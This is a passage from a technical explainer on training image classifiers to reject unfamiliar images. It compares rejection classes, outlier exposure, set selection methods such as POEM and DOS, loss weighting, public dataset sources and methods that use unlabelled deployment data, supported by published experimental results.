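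The number of candidates limits this ratio. With k = 4, a set of 1,000 candidates can reach at most 4,000 known images, so a developer should compare sets of equal size. Abbasi and colleagues drew 10,000 images from each set, or fewer where a set was smaller. They found that the sets ranked in the same order for other values of k.

A candidate has four nearest neighbours however far away they are, so a remote set can still have a high coverage ratio. The third measure, coverage distance, is the average distance from the candidates to their neighbours:

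D = (sum of the distances from each candidate to its k nearest known images) / (k·M)

where M is the number of candidates. Abbasi and colleagues give it less weight than the other two, because their main concern is whether the set covers all the classes.

Random noise shows why one measure isn't enough. For the house-number classifier, noise had a high coverage ratio but very low entropy, because the network assigned most of it to a few digits. Noise therefore ranked among the least protective sets by these measures, and networks trained on it did reject the fewest unfamiliar images on average.

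### Do the scores predict the results?

Abbasi and colleagues trained a network with a rejection class on each candidate set. The table compares the most and least protective collections of real images.

| Known classes | Rejection set | Known images classified correctly | Known images rejected | Unfamiliar images rejected, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | iSUN, a set of scenes (least protective) | 95.11% | 0% | 47.23% |
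| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 (most protective) | 95.38% | 0.34% | 99.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (least protective) | 87.75% | 0.03% | 21.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 without overlapping classes (most protective) | 85.37% | 5.65% | 85.10% |

The classifier trained with the better set for CIFAR-10 refused one known image in eighteen. It got 85.37% of the known images right, compared with 88.04% for an ordinary classifier. It also gave fewer wrong answers, 8.97% instead of 11.95%, because some of the images it refused were ones it would otherwise have misclassified. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a refusal does compared with a wrong answer.

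The averages appear to include the set each network trained on, which makes the worst result look better than it is. If the 21% covers five or six sets, and the network rejected nearly all the house numbers it had trained to reject, these alone would account for 17 to 20 of the 21 points, and the network would have rejected almost nothing from the other sets.

Abbasi and colleagues also tried outlier exposure, this time averaging only over sets the network had not trained on. For CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 26% with CIFAR-100 as the training outliers, 34% with Tiny ImageNet, 39% with the LSUN scenes, 75% with house numbers and 77% with iSUN. The set ranked best on the measures therefore had the lowest FPR95, though the set ranked worst had only the second highest. Tiny ImageNet gave a slightly higher AUROC than CIFAR-100, 0.939 against 0.930. Each average leaves out a different test set, so small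 differences mean little.

The measures therefore seem good enough for discarding poor sets, and a developer could then train on the two or three that remain. However, the evidence is limited to two image tasks, with a handful of candidate sets for each. A third task used recordings of city sounds, and the most protective set raised the average rejection rate from 26% to 55%.

CIFAR-100 was the best set for both image tasks, although its animals and household objects look nothing like house numbers. The training images therefore did not have to look like the known classes to a person. CIFAR-100 must have worked for house numbers because the digit classifier spread its pictures over all ten digits.

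### More kinds of image, or just more images?

Liznerski and colleagues tested whether the variety of outlier images matters by changing the number of classes they came from. Each CIFAR-10 class served in turn as the normal class, and the outliers for training came from randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes, with ten repetitions per normal class. Detection improved as they added outlier classes, but a single one already worked well. For example, a network trained only to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting images that weren't cars, even though the test included no beavers.

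They conclude that variety matters less than one might expect and that having many images may be enough. But each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so every added class also added 500 images, and the improvement could come from the extra classes or from the extra images.

A single outlier class can hardly surround the cars in feature space, so the network must have learned something more general. Features such as wheels and straight metal edges separate cars from beavers, but also from birds and horses. A single outlier class probably works less well when the known classes are varied, because no short list of features then describes everything the classifier should accept. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with a hundred known classes, a rejection set from a single group did clearly worse than one of the same size spread evenly across groups, so a varied set is the safer choice for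 a broad classifier.

### What one image can do

Liznerski and colleagues also searched for the best and worst single unfamiliar image to train with. They started with 64 random candidates and trained one network per candidate, using only that image and the full normal class. Over 50 rounds, they favoured the candidates with the highest test scores and swapped some for similar-looking images. To find the worst image, they favoured the lowest scores.

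With the best single images, the one-class method, which accepts a ball around the known images, averaged an AUROC of 0.793 on ten ImageNet classes. An ordinary two-way classifier reached 0.755 with its own best images but only 0.263 with its worst, which means it wrongly ranked almost three out of four pairs of one known and one unknown image. On CIFAR-10, the one-class method ranged from 0.433 to 0.777, and one ideal image helped it about as much as 32 random ones.

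This search is no use for choosing images, because it needed more than 6,500 training runs for each normal class and scored the candidates on the test images, which a developer would not have. It does show that a rejection set of one or a few images is risky. The best images it found are also little help in deciding what to look for. With ships as the normal class, the best outliers for the one-class method were brownish outdoor photographs, while those for the ordinary classifier included greenery, stylised text and a picture that was mostly sky.

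### How close should the images be?

Images with colours similar to the normal class were more common among the worst single images. Liznerski and colleagues note that this conflicts with earlier work, which found near outliers useful, and suggest that the earlier finding may not hold when there are few outliers.

A likely reason is that a network trained on one near image learns to reject it by an accidental detail. If a photograph has the same blue and grey as most ship pictures, the network has to rely on something like a red patch in one corner, which doesn't help it reject other unfamiliar images. A brown field, by contrast, differs from ships in ways that many other pictures also do. With thousands of near images, the accidental details vary, so only the real differences from the known classes remain useful. However, "near" in this experiment mostly means similar in colour, and a picture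 can resemble a ship in shape or setting without sharing its colours.

The argument for near images is that the network can learn from them where the boundary should run. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) analyses a model with two round clusters, one of known images and one of unfamiliar ones. It proves an upper limit on the error rate, and this limit falls as the training outliers get closer to the boundary between the clusters. The best boundary in this model is flat, so outliers near any part of it help, but when the known classes need a closed boundary, outliers near one part of it leave the rest unconstrained.

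Closeness alone can therefore make a rejection set worse. The greedy rule in a method called ATOM picks the pool images that the classifier is most confident belong to known classes. Jiang and colleagues found that this rule took almost twice as many images from one of their six groups as from another. With the 300,000 web images as the pool and CIFAR-100 as the known classes, greedy choice had an average FPR95 of 50%, against 40% for random choice. The greedy set was as large as the known training set, so a shortage of images cannot explain its worse result.

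Near images are not always necessary either, at least when the known classes are narrow. Shah's leaf classifier learned to reject flowers by training on general photographs. Nobody had chosen these photographs for their likeness to leaves, although some may have shown plants. For a broader classifier with a large pool available, it seems best to look for near images on all sides of the known classes.

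### Choosing from a large pool

POEM and DOS both choose new images throughout training, because an image that is hard at the start may become easy later. They differ in how they avoid the greedy rule's one-sided choices.

Before each pass through the training data, POEM takes 400,000 random images from its pool and keeps the 50,000 closest to the boundary between known and unfamiliar images. It estimates this boundary with f, a linear function of the network's features that is zero on the boundary and positive on the unfamiliar side. An image with f = 0.2 has an estimated probability of 0.55 of being unfamiliar, so it is useful for training, while one with f = 5 has a probability of 0.99 and would add little to training.

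The estimate of the boundary may be wrong, especially early on, so POEM keeps a probability distribution over possible boundaries. In each pass, it draws one boundary at random, chooses the images closest to it, and then updates the distribution. Because the boundary changes between passes, POEM chooses images from parts of the pool that it would miss if it always used its single best estimate.

Ming and colleagues report that POEM had an average FPR95 of 15.1% with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and small ImageNet pictures as the pool. Choosing images at random with the same training loss gave 19.3%, and using three times as many random images in each pass gave 19.2%, so choosing images better helped more than using more of them. Training took 10.3 hours with POEM and 5.0 with random choice. POEM trains the known-class logits to be large on known images and small on others, rather than adding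 a rejection class.

DOS (diverse outlier sampling) uses a rejection class. At each training step, Jiang and colleagues take a small batch of candidates from the pool and rescale their feature vectors to the same length, so that images with unusually large features do not dominate. They then group the candidates into 64 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. From each cluster, they pick the image with the lowest rejection output, the one the network rejects least strongly. The network then trains on these 64 images, labelled as the rejection class, together with 64 images from known classes.

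The table shows the average FPR95 in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. The random, greedy and DOS networks all have a rejection class and use the same loss, so they differ only in the choice of images.

| Known classes | Pool | Random | Greedy | POEM | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 300,000 web images | 39.9% | 50.2% | 55.7% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet pictures | 7.6% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
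| 10 ImageNet classes | The other 990 classes | 28.5% | 52.6% | not tested | 20.7% |

DOS performed best in all three settings and hardly affected accuracy on the known classes. The pool mattered more than the selection method, since randomly chosen ImageNet pictures gave far better results than web images chosen by DOS. POEM went from second best to worst when the pool changed. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller pool, but they ran every method with its default settings, so tuning might have helped.

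The gain with the web images is also uneven, with about two thirds of it coming from two of the six test sets, the shrunken LSUN scenes and iSUN. FPR95 on the shrunken LSUN fell from 38% to 8%. The results of Shen and colleagues suggested that traces of file preparation may make those images easy to spot. On the other four sets, average FPR95 fell from 40% to 32%, though it rose from 55% to 60% on Places365.

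Shrinking the pool to a quarter of its images had little effect on DOS in the ImageNet setting, where FPR95 rose from 20.7% to 22.0%. The method also worked with a different loss. When Jiang and colleagues used it with the kind of training that POEM uses, on CIFAR-100 and the web images, FPR95 was 29.4%, compared with 37.7% when images were chosen at random. The clustering took 12% of the time for each training step, but the network needed fewer passes to reach its best results.

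*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) extends the idea of an even spread to known classes with very different numbers of training images. For each candidate image, it adds up the probabilities that the classifier gives to the rare classes. A high total means the image resembles a rare class, a low total means it resembles a common class, and a total in between means it resembles neither in particular. The method takes equal numbers of all three kinds, so the selection includes images that resemble rare classes as well as common ones.

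Other methods add variety to a set of outliers the developer already has. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) describes two of them, DivOE and DiverseMix. DivOE uses adversarial attack techniques to make the outliers' features more varied, and DiverseMix blends outliers with one another.

How much careful selection helps depends on the starting network. The networks in the table were not pretrained. Jiang and colleagues also started from CLIP, the model pretrained on images and captions, with the same ten ImageNet classes and the same pool. Without any outliers, the best detector they tried had an FPR95 of 9.5%. Training a rejection class on randomly chosen images lowered that to 5.7%, and choosing the images with DOS lowered it to 3.4%. A varied random sample may therefore be good enough for a developer who starts from a strong pretrained network, at least until the remaining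 errors cause serious problems.

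## How should the images be labelled and weighted in training?

A sensible starting point is to give the rejection set about as much total weight in training as all the known images combined, regardless of its size. If its images already have their own labels, such as the names of rare diseases, it is probably worth giving each label a separate output and adding those outputs together. The choice between a rejection class and outlier exposure seems to matter less, and neither usually reduces accuracy much on ordinary images of the known classes.

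### Balancing a large rejection set

A rejection set is often much larger than any known class, because general photographs are easier to find than leaves with a particular disease. Its share of the training images, r, then determines how readily the classifier rejects. Bisgin and colleagues correct for this with the class weights in the loss:

w_c = N / (C · N_c)

Here N is the total number of training images, C the number of outputs including the rejection class, and N_c the number of images in class c.

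Suppose there are 10 known classes of 1,000 images each and a rejection set of 20,000. N is then 30,000 and C is 11. Each known image gets a weight of 30,000 / (11 × 1,000), or 2.73, and each rejection image gets 30,000 / (11 × 20,000), or 0.14. One known image counts as much as 20 rejection images, and the rejection set's share of the total weight falls from two thirds to one eleventh.

A developer could also give the rejection set half of the total weight. The table compares the three options for this example. The last two columns show the ideal rejection output, from the Bayes formula, at points where one kind of image is ten times as dense as the other.

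| Weighting | Weight of a known image | Weight of a rejection image | Effective r | Known images ten times as dense | Rejection images ten times as dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Equal weight per class | 2.73 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Half for the rejection set | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Bisgin and colleagues argue that without weights, their network would have learned only the largest class well. Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023) saw a similar result with faces in *LORD*, a comparison of ways to train with unfamiliar data. They had three photographs of each of 610 known people and one of each of 1,070 strangers, who shared a single rejection class. The network mostly predicted "unknown".

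Although the strangers made up only 37% of the photographs, the rejection class was over 350 times larger than any one known class. Until the network learns to tell the faces apart, it does best by giving every photograph an output of 0.37 for rejection and about 0.001 for each known person, so it rejects everyone. With three photographs per person, it may never learn to do much better.

Koch and colleagues did not see this problem on CIFAR-100, where they used 60 known classes of 500 images each and a rejection set of 10,000. As in the worked example, the rejection set was 20 times the size of each known class. Weights therefore probably matter most when each known class has few images.

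### Controlling the mix in each batch

Networks train on one small batch of images at a time, and a developer can fix how many images in each batch come from the rejection set. Jiang and colleagues' method, for instance, uses equal numbers of known and rejection images, which sets r to 0.5 without any weights. In the worked example, one pass through the 10,000 known images would then use only half of the rejection set, and later passes could use the rest.

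Whether the number of images in a batch affects their influence depends on how the loss is averaged. Bitterwolf and colleagues used rejection batches twice as large as the known ones, but averaged the loss over each kind separately and multiplied the rejection part by a factor λ. This makes r equal to λ / (1 + λ), so λ = 1 gives 0.5 whatever the batch sizes. The larger batch only exposes the network to more varied images at each step. If they had averaged over all the images together, r would have been 0.67.

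They also varied λ for a rejection class trained on Open Images, a large collection of photographs. The table gives FPR95 for images that the networks had not trained on. They scored each image with a measure almost identical to its highest known-class probability.

| λ | r | CIFAR-10 classifier, average | CIFAR-100 classifier, average | CIFAR-100 classifier, house numbers | CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 images |
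|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 16.2% | 41.2% | 67.4% | 82.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 15.8% | 42.1% | 49.9% | 82.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 15.1% | 36.1% | 43.9% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 16.6% | 33.4% | 37.3% | 84.5% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 17.5% | 32.6% | 35.3% | 82.7% |

With ten known classes, the weight hardly mattered. With a hundred, a low weight made the network much worse at rejecting far images such as house numbers, while near images were almost equally hard to reject at every weight. Accuracy on the hundred known classes stayed between 76.9% and 77.6%, so heavier weights did not visibly reduce it. Small differences in the averages may be due to chance, since five repeat runs of the CIFAR-100 classifier at λ = 1 had a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

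The low weight probably made the network learn less from the rejection set. A developer cannot correct this later by moving the threshold, because FPR95 already uses a separate threshold for each network.

This is a reason to be wary of giving every class equal weight when there are many known classes. With a hundred known classes, the formula sets r at about 0.01, far below the lowest value in the table. Balancing the rejection set against the known images as a whole avoids this, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend λ = 1 as a default.

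### One rejection class or several?

A rejection class puts unrelated images, such as flowers, cars and tax forms, under one label. Koch and colleagues regard this as its main weakness, because the network has to learn one description that fits them all. Using a separate output for each kind of unfamiliar image would make each kind easier to describe.

Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this on photographs of skin conditions. The known classes were 26 common conditions, with 8,854 training cases of one to six photographs each. The rejection set had 1,111 cases of 68 rare conditions, some of which had only one or two cases each. The unfamiliar test cases came from 65 other rare conditions that the classifier had never trained on. These are near images, and most came from the same clinics as the known ones.

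One version of the network had a single rejection class. Another had 68 extra outputs, one per rare condition, and used their sum as the rejection score. The sum matters because a new disease may resemble several of the rare ones a little. If 30 of the extra outputs are 0.02 each and a known condition gets 0.25, the known condition has the highest single output, but the rejection score is 0.6.

Guha Roy and colleagues also tried adding a second term to the loss:

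L = L_fine + λ · L_coarse

L_fine is the usual loss over all 94 outputs. L_coarse is the loss for classifying a case as known or unfamiliar, using the summed probabilities. For an image of a rare condition, L_coarse falls as the network puts more probability on any of the rare conditions, even the wrong one. All results in the table use the same pretrained network.

| Training | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on known conditions |
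|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases only, confidence threshold | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One rejection class | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 68 rejection outputs | 0.783 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| 68 outputs and the coarse term, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| 68 outputs and the coarse term, λ = 1 | 0.713 | 80.7% | 50.5% |

Separate outputs improved AUROC and accuracy but not FPR95, which fell only when a small coarse term was added. A large coarse term ruined the classifier, because the network then learned mostly to separate common conditions from rare ones rather than to tell the common ones apart.

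Guha Roy and colleagues compared a single rejection class with separate outputs plus a small coarse term, using four kinds of pretraining. The combination had a higher AUROC with all four, by 2 to 4 points out of 100, but its accuracy on the known conditions was lower with three of them, by 2.3 to 5.3 points. This loss may have occurred because they selected each network at the stage of training where it was best at rejection, and accuracy peaked at a different stage. The coarse term could also be the cause, since they tested separate outputs without it on only one kind of pretraining.

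Increasing the number of rare conditions in training also helped. With 17 conditions and 230 cases, AUROC was 0.731, barely better than with none. It rose to 0.774 with 34 conditions and 0.787 with 51, and was still rising slowly at 68. The number of cases grew along with the number of conditions, so these results don't separate the effect of more labels from that of more images.

Labels may matter less for general photographs, as they did for Fort and colleagues' best network, and many rejection sets have none. An alternative to labels is to give the rejection class several logits and use the highest, so the network can divide up the images itself. Bisgin and colleagues tested this approach, which comes from a method called PROSER, with 1 to 100 logits, and the best number varied over that whole range with no clear pattern.

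Koch and colleagues also considered giving each unfamiliar image its own label. This worked about as well as other labelling methods for some classifiers that do not use deep networks. They did not test it on deep networks because the output layer becomes too large. In the worked example, with 512 features, the output layer would need about 10 million weights for 20,010 outputs, compared with under 6,000 for 11 outputs.

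### Training without a class for unfamiliar images

Koch and colleagues also tested using unfamiliar images only as counterexamples to the known classes, without giving them a class of their own. For deep networks they used the entropic open-set loss, which gives unfamiliar images the same training target as outlier exposure. This loss beat a classifier trained only on known images on all three datasets. A single rejection class did about as well on two of them but failed on the small face dataset. The rejection class gave no benefit on CIFAR-100 when they counted only unfamiliar classes absent from training.

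Bisgin and colleagues made a larger comparison in which the known and unfamiliar images all came from ImageNet classes, so the networks could not rely on differences between collections. The table gives AUROC for three ways of training the same type of network, with the highest known-class probability as the score in every case.

| Known classes | Unfamiliar test images | Known images only | Rejection class | Entropic open-set loss |
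|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Other four-legged animals, in training | 0.781 | 0.957 | 0.993 |
| Dogs | Devices, vehicles and food, new | 0.881 | 0.888 | 0.966 |
| Some hunting dogs | Other hunting dogs, in training | 0.702 | 0.865 | 0.918 |
| Some hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals, new | 0.773 | 0.762 | 0.818 |
| Mixed | Similar classes, in training | 0.736 | 0.839 | 0.912 |
| Mixed | Similar classes, new | 0.801 | 0.810 | 0.834 |

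The rejection class helped a lot with new photographs of the kinds it had trained on, but hardly at all with new kinds. Bisgin and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, the share of known images that a classifier both accepts and labels correctly when it lets through 10% of unfamiliar ones. For dogs against new kinds, this share was 55% with either a plain threshold or the rejection class, and 67% with the entropic loss. For the mixed classes, the three methods were within three percentage points of each other.

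In the easiest case, scoring images by the highest logit instead of the highest probability worked as well as changing the training. With this score, Bisgin and colleagues' ordinary dog classifier reached an AUROC of 0.969 on devices, vehicles and food without having trained on any unfamiliar images. The change helped much less with the mixed classes, where AUROC rose from 0.801 to 0.836.

Apart from the labels, the entropic loss also had an advantage in weighting in this comparison. Bisgin and colleagues gave every unfamiliar image a full weight of 1 under the entropic loss, but used equal class weights for the rejection class, so all the unfamiliar images together counted only as much as one known class. They acknowledge the difference and suggest trying weights in between. The results for λ on CIFAR-100 suggest that heavier weights could have helped the rejection class.

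### Do these methods estimate the same thing?

Bitterwolf and colleagues asked whether a rejection class and outlier exposure differ in principle. Let a be the probability that an image belongs to a known class (1 minus the ideal rejection output), and let c be the share of that probability belonging to the most likely known class. In a classifier with a rejection class, the highest known-class probability is then a·c.

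For outlier exposure, the ideal output is the average of the training targets at that point. Known images have a target of 1 for their own class, and unfamiliar ones have 1/K for every class. With equal total weights, the highest probability is therefore

a·c + (1 − a)/K

Both methods estimate a and c but combine them differently. Suppose there are ten known classes. One image has an even chance of being known, but if it is known, its class is fairly clear (a = 0.5, c = 0.9). Another is very likely to be known, but it could equally belong to either of two classes (a = 0.9, c = 0.5). By the rejection output alone, the second image is much safer to accept. The product a·c is 0.45 for both, and outlier exposure gives the first a slightly higher score, 0.50 against 0.46.

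Outlier exposure and a rejection class performed almost equally well when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them with the same network, schedule and weights on five combinations of known classes and rejection sets. Average FPR95 was 61% for an ordinary classifier and between 19% and 20% for outlier exposure and for a rejection class with either of its two scores. This makes it more likely that the weights caused much of the gap that Bisgin and colleagues found. On the skin photographs, the rejection class did better than outlier exposure, so neither method is consistently better.

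The two scores differ much more on individual test sets than on average. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and Open Images as the rejection set, the rejection output accepted 2% of house numbers and the highest known-class probability accepted 8%. On CIFAR-100 images, the rejection output accepted 72%, against 55% for the highest known-class probability and 60% for an ordinary classifier. Traces of file preparation may again partly explain the high CIFAR-100 figure, because the rejection output reflects how much an image resembles the rejection set, and both CIFAR sets come from the same collection of tiny web pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the highest known-class probability as the safer score when the developer does not know what kinds of images to expect.

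They also tested a separate yes-or-no output for whether an image is "known", which shares the network's features but not its softmax. This output can learn from known images that nobody has sorted into classes. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had class labels, this design reached 87% accuracy and an FPR95 of 30%, using Open Images as the rejection set. Outlier exposure, which could use only the labelled tenth, reached 73% accuracy and an FPR95 of 86%. An apple grower with thousands of unsorted leaf photographs might therefore do better with this design than with an ordinary rejection class.

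### What do the known classes lose?

With a rejection class, the known classes usually lose little accuracy on ordinary test images. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' main experiments, accuracy with a rejection class was 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and 77.6% on CIFAR-100, the same as or slightly better than without one. In Bisgin and colleagues' three tests, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.7 points. On the skin photographs, it rose by 3.7 points, perhaps because the network learned more about skin from the rare conditions.

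The figures from Bisgin and colleagues and from Guha Roy and colleagues are based only on which known class scores highest, so they leave out known images that the classifier would refuse. Abbasi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier refused one known image in eighteen, which shows that refusals can be the larger problem.

Altered images of known objects, such as noisy photographs, may be a bigger problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier lost more than 10% in accuracy with outlier exposure. The paper tested a rejection class only on how well it detected unfamiliar images. The network with the rejection class had keyboards and porcupines as its known classes and cups and skyscrapers as its rejection set. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than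 like cups.

The 10% figure therefore may not apply to a rejection class. In theory, neither method should change which known class scores highest, since outlier exposure adds the same amount to every class and a rejection class scales them all down by the same factor. The loss must come from how real networks learn, and a rejection class trains on the same images, so it could suffer similarly. A classifier with a rejection class can also reject a blurred photo of a dog when "dog" is still its best guess among the known classes. A developer can check for both problems by altering some test images of known classes, or taking new ones with a different camera, and counting wrong answers and rejections separately.

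## Where can real unfamiliar images be collected?

Real unfamiliar images come mainly from public photo collections and from pictures users submit to the classifier after launch. Public collections are available before launch and cover a huge range of subjects, but their terms may rule out commercial use. User-submitted pictures can work far better, though mostly against kinds of image that have already appeared. Both sources also contain objects from the classifier's own classes. These do the most harm when they look different from the labelled training images, because the classifier then learns to reject those classes in unfamiliar settings.

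### Public photo collections

80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection used in the first experiments on outlier exposure, is no longer a reasonable choice. Its creators at MIT withdrew it in June 2020, after other researchers found racist and sexist labels in it, and asked people to delete their copies. The images were only 32 pixels wide and too numerous to check by eye. Many researchers now use a cleaned set of 300,000 images instead, but it is a subset of the same collection, so some objections to how the original was made still apply.

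The large version of ImageNet has about 14 million photographs, each with a category label, so a developer can delete the categories that match the known classes. However, ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial research and teaching.

For a commercial product, Google's Open Images looks safer. Google lists its photographs, about nine million of them, under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use with attribution, but doesn't guarantee that every photograph has that licence.

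LAION-5B is far larger, but it contains only links and captions for nearly six billion web images, so developers have to download the images themselves. Copyright in each image stays with its owner. The non-profit LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The captions help developers find subjects that have no category in the labelled collections.

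### A set built from a classifier's mistakes

Shah's rejection set for apple leaves came from ImageNet-O, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built from the large ImageNet (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They removed the thousand standard classes, ran the remaining photographs through ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and kept those it assigned to a standard class with high confidence. From these, they chose 2,000 high-quality pictures by hand.

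The large and standard versions of ImageNet came from the same collection process, so ImageNet-O should differ from the standard classes in content but not in how the files were prepared. This makes it harder for a network to tell the two apart by their source instead of their content. The benefit disappears when the known images come from somewhere else, as Shah's orchard photographs did.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed ImageNet-O as a test, and the way they selected its pictures makes it a biased training set. It contains only pictures that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a standard class. DenseNet-121, a second type of classifier, also did little better than guessing on ImageNet-O, so these errors are partly common to other networks. In ImageNet-A, a companion set of difficult photographs of known objects, Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associated snow with shovels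 and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. ImageNet-O probably contains many pictures that similarly share a background, colour or texture with a standard class.

Such a set can also overrepresent a few kinds of mistake. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues limited each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, to 15 appearances on their shortlist. They mention no such limit for ImageNet-O. A developer who copies the method should probably add one, because choosing only the most confident mistakes did worse than choosing at random in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

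None of this matters much for apple leaves, because a picture that ResNet-50 misclassifies as a monkey isn't especially likely to fool a leaf classifier. For Shah's purposes, ImageNet-O was close to a varied sample of general photographs, so Shah's good results are not evidence that collecting a classifier's mistakes works better than collecting images at random.

### Pictures from the classifier's own use

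A deployed classifier receives unlabelled images, some from known classes and some unfamiliar. Researchers call this mixture wild data and write π for the share of unfamiliar images in it. Wild data costs little to collect, but the images belong to users and may show people or homes, so the developer needs permission to keep them.

Wild images are not labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called WOODS that works without these labels. It trains the network to reject as many wild images as possible, within two limits. The network may reject at most a set share of the labelled known images, usually 5%, and its classification loss on those images must stay below a set value.

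Suppose 1,000 wild images include 900 known and 100 unfamiliar ones. If the known ones resemble the labelled images, the network can reject only about 45 of them under the first limit. Any further rejections have to come from the 100 unfamiliar images, so the network must identify those to reject as many wild images as possible.

WOODS has no rejection class. It uses a score called the energy:

E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

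The network rejects an image when its energy, E, is above zero, which happens when all its logits are low. An image with logits of 9 and 5 has the same softmax probabilities as one with logits of −5 and −9, but WOODS accepts the first, whose energy is −9.0, and rejects the second, whose energy is 5.0.

WOODS enforces the limits by adding a penalty to the loss when the network exceeds one. The penalty grows if the network still exceeds a limit after a pass through the data. This makes training more delicate than with a fixed loss.

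### A pool that matches the test images

Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested WOODS with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and a pool in which 10% of the images were unfamiliar. When the pool contained the same kind of unfamiliar image as the test, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 11.5%. Outlier exposure, which treated the whole pool as unfamiliar, had 18.9%, and the best detector trained only on known images had 59.6%.

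When the unfamiliar part of the pool came from the 300,000 web images instead, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 54.3% on the same five test sets. On house numbers, FPR95 rose from 0.5% to 72%. Most of the benefit of wild data in these tests therefore came from the network having already seen the kind of image it later had to reject. A classifier that people use for the same purpose every day may get that benefit, but wild data gives it little protection against the first picture of a new kind.

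### How the share of unfamiliar images matters

The table shows how the average FPR95 changed with π when the pool included the web images and the test sets contained other kinds of images.

| Share of pool that is unfamiliar (π) | Outlier exposure | WOODS |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| 10% | 73.6% | 54.3% |
| 20% | 64.7% | 50.8% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 46.6% |

Outlier exposure performs much worse when the pool is mostly known images, because it trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on every image in the pool. The performance of WOODS drops much less. Outlier exposure does slightly better when all the images are unfamiliar, so the added complexity of WOODS is only worthwhile when the pool is mixed.

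Katz-Samuels and colleagues also prove that, for a classifier with two known classes, WOODS falls short of the best possible detector by an amount at most proportional to the sampling error divided by π. If the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, as it often does, then lowering π from 50% to 5% requires 100 times as many images for the same guarantee. This is a worst case, and the decline in the table is much gentler. The proof also depends on the network being unable to fit arbitrary labels, but large networks can fit them. Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue that their training procedure restrains the network enough, but they do not prove it.

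Researchers disagree about what share of the pictures a classifier receives in use will be unfamiliar. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect most to show known classes. Shah expects deployed systems to accumulate a larger share of unfamiliar pictures than the apple-leaf study, which used a roughly equal mixture. The share must vary between applications, but a developer can estimate it by checking a small random sample. If 50 of 500 randomly chosen pictures are unfamiliar, the true share is probably between 7% and 13%.

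### Sorting the pool first

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) takes a more direct approach called SAL ("separate and learn"). SAL picks out the wild images that are probably unfamiliar, then trains a yes-or-no output to tell them from labelled known images.

To sort the pool, SAL starts with a classifier trained on the known classes. For each wild image, it calculates the gradient, a list of numbers describing how the network's weights should change to fit that image better, using the network's own prediction in place of the missing label. It then subtracts the average gradient of the labelled images from each wild image's gradient and finds the single direction in which the results are largest overall. An image's score is the square of its position along that direction. Known images tend to score near zero because the network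 already fits them well. SAL treats an image as unfamiliar if it scores higher than about 95% of the labelled images.

Du and colleagues measured this filter's errors using CIFAR-100 as the known classes and textures as the unfamiliar images. The fourth column is calculated from the two error rates.

| Unfamiliar share of pool | Unfamiliar images missed | Known images wrongly selected | Known images among those selected | FPR95 after training |
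|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 48% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 32% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 19% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 6% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 26% | 4.8% | 0.7% | 5.9% |

A filter that wrongly selects only 3.1% of known images can still produce a rejection set in which nearly half the images are known. In a pool of 100,000 images with 5,000 unfamiliar ones, it selects 2,945 known images and 3,150 unfamiliar ones. Even so, FPR95 was about the same as with a much cleaner set.

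The formula for the ideal rejection output explains how this is possible. Let c be the share of known images hidden in the rejection set, and suppose they look just like the labelled ones. The density of the rejection set is then (1−c)·q(x) + c·p(x), and its ratio to the density of known images is

(1−c)·q(x)/p(x) + c

This still rises with q/p, so the ranking stays the same and only the threshold has to move, as with a change in r. In practice, a large c narrows the gap between the two groups, so random errors in training do more damage.

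### What SAL can and cannot detect

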